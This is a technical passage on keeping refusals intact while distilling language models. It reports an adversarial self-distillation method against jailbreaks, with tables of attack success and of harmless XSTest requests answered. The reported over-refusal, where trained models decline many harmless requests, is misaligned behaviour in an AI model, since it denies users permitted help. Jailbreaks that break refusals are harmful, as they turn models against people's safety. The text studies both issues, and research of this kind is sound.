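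The best evidence for changing the prompts comes from experiments that rewarded "I don't know" on unanswerable mathematics problems. They measured this cautious response directly and restored it in most models with only 10 percent of the training data. However, they used reinforcement learning and also changed the reward on those problems.

A safety teacher helps by making refusal the usual answer. If a student refuses a request 1 percent of the time, reverse KL pushes it toward refusal 13 times as strongly with a teacher that refuses 99 percent of the time as with one that refuses 2 percent of the time. This suits plainly harmful requests, especially if no other teacher handles them. On a borderline request, a safety teacher would replace an occasional refusal with a nearly constant one, which may not be what the developer wants.

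Developers can also give more weight to the tokens that begin or express a refusal. SafeSteer, which did measure safety, lowered attack success rates this way, but choosing the wrong tokens made one model far less safe.

### Anchoring a student to its starting model

Another option is to penalize the student for moving away from its own earlier behavior. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, use this to limit over-refusal while training models to resist jailbreaks. The student receives a harmful request that an attack has altered. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that sees the original request, which it usually refuses. Training applies reverse KL to student responses that a judge rates as harmful. The anchor is a second reverse KL term on harmless requests, where student and teacher see the same prompt:

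loss = reverse KL on attacked requests + λ × reverse KL on harmless requests

The researchers measured both safety and over-refusal. They compared their method with an earlier defense, DAT, which fine-tunes a model on fixed refusals and penalizes harmful responses. An attack counts as successful here if any of several methods broke the model's refusal of a request:

| Model | Harmful requests broken by at least one attack | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
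|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

In an ablation, a Llama student trained for one round with the anchor answered 75.6 percent of the harmless requests, and a student trained without it answered none. Under supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 40.4 percent with an anchor and 1.2 percent without one.

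Students trained with reverse KL still varied the wording of their responses. In 100,000 responses to unaltered harmful requests, the self-distilled model gave 99,981 distinct responses. The Qwen model trained with DAT gave only 268, and one of them made up 99.66 percent of its total. The two models differ in more than the divergence, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that they still need a matched test with forward KL.

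The same idea could protect refusals when a developer distills mathematics or coding skills. The specialist model would be the teacher for its own subject, and the starting model for harmful and borderline requests. The experiment did not test this setup, but the over-refusal that remained suggests two precautions.

One option is to choose anchor prompts that resemble the behavior at risk. The Qwen model was trained with ordinary chat prompts as its anchor, and it went from refusing 8 percent of harmless questions containing words with a second, violent meaning to refusing 68 percent. For Llama, half of the anchor prompts were harmless requests that looked harmful. The final Llama model answered more of the XSTest requests, although other training settings also differed.

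The other precaution is to keep the original model as the reference throughout. Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with the latest student at the start of each round, so the anchor could not undo changes from earlier rounds. Small losses could have accumulated over Qwen's five training rounds and Llama's seven. Even a fixed anchor, if it used reverse KL, would do little to restore a minority refusal that had nearly disappeared, so a developer might reasonably use forward KL for the anchor on borderline prompts only.
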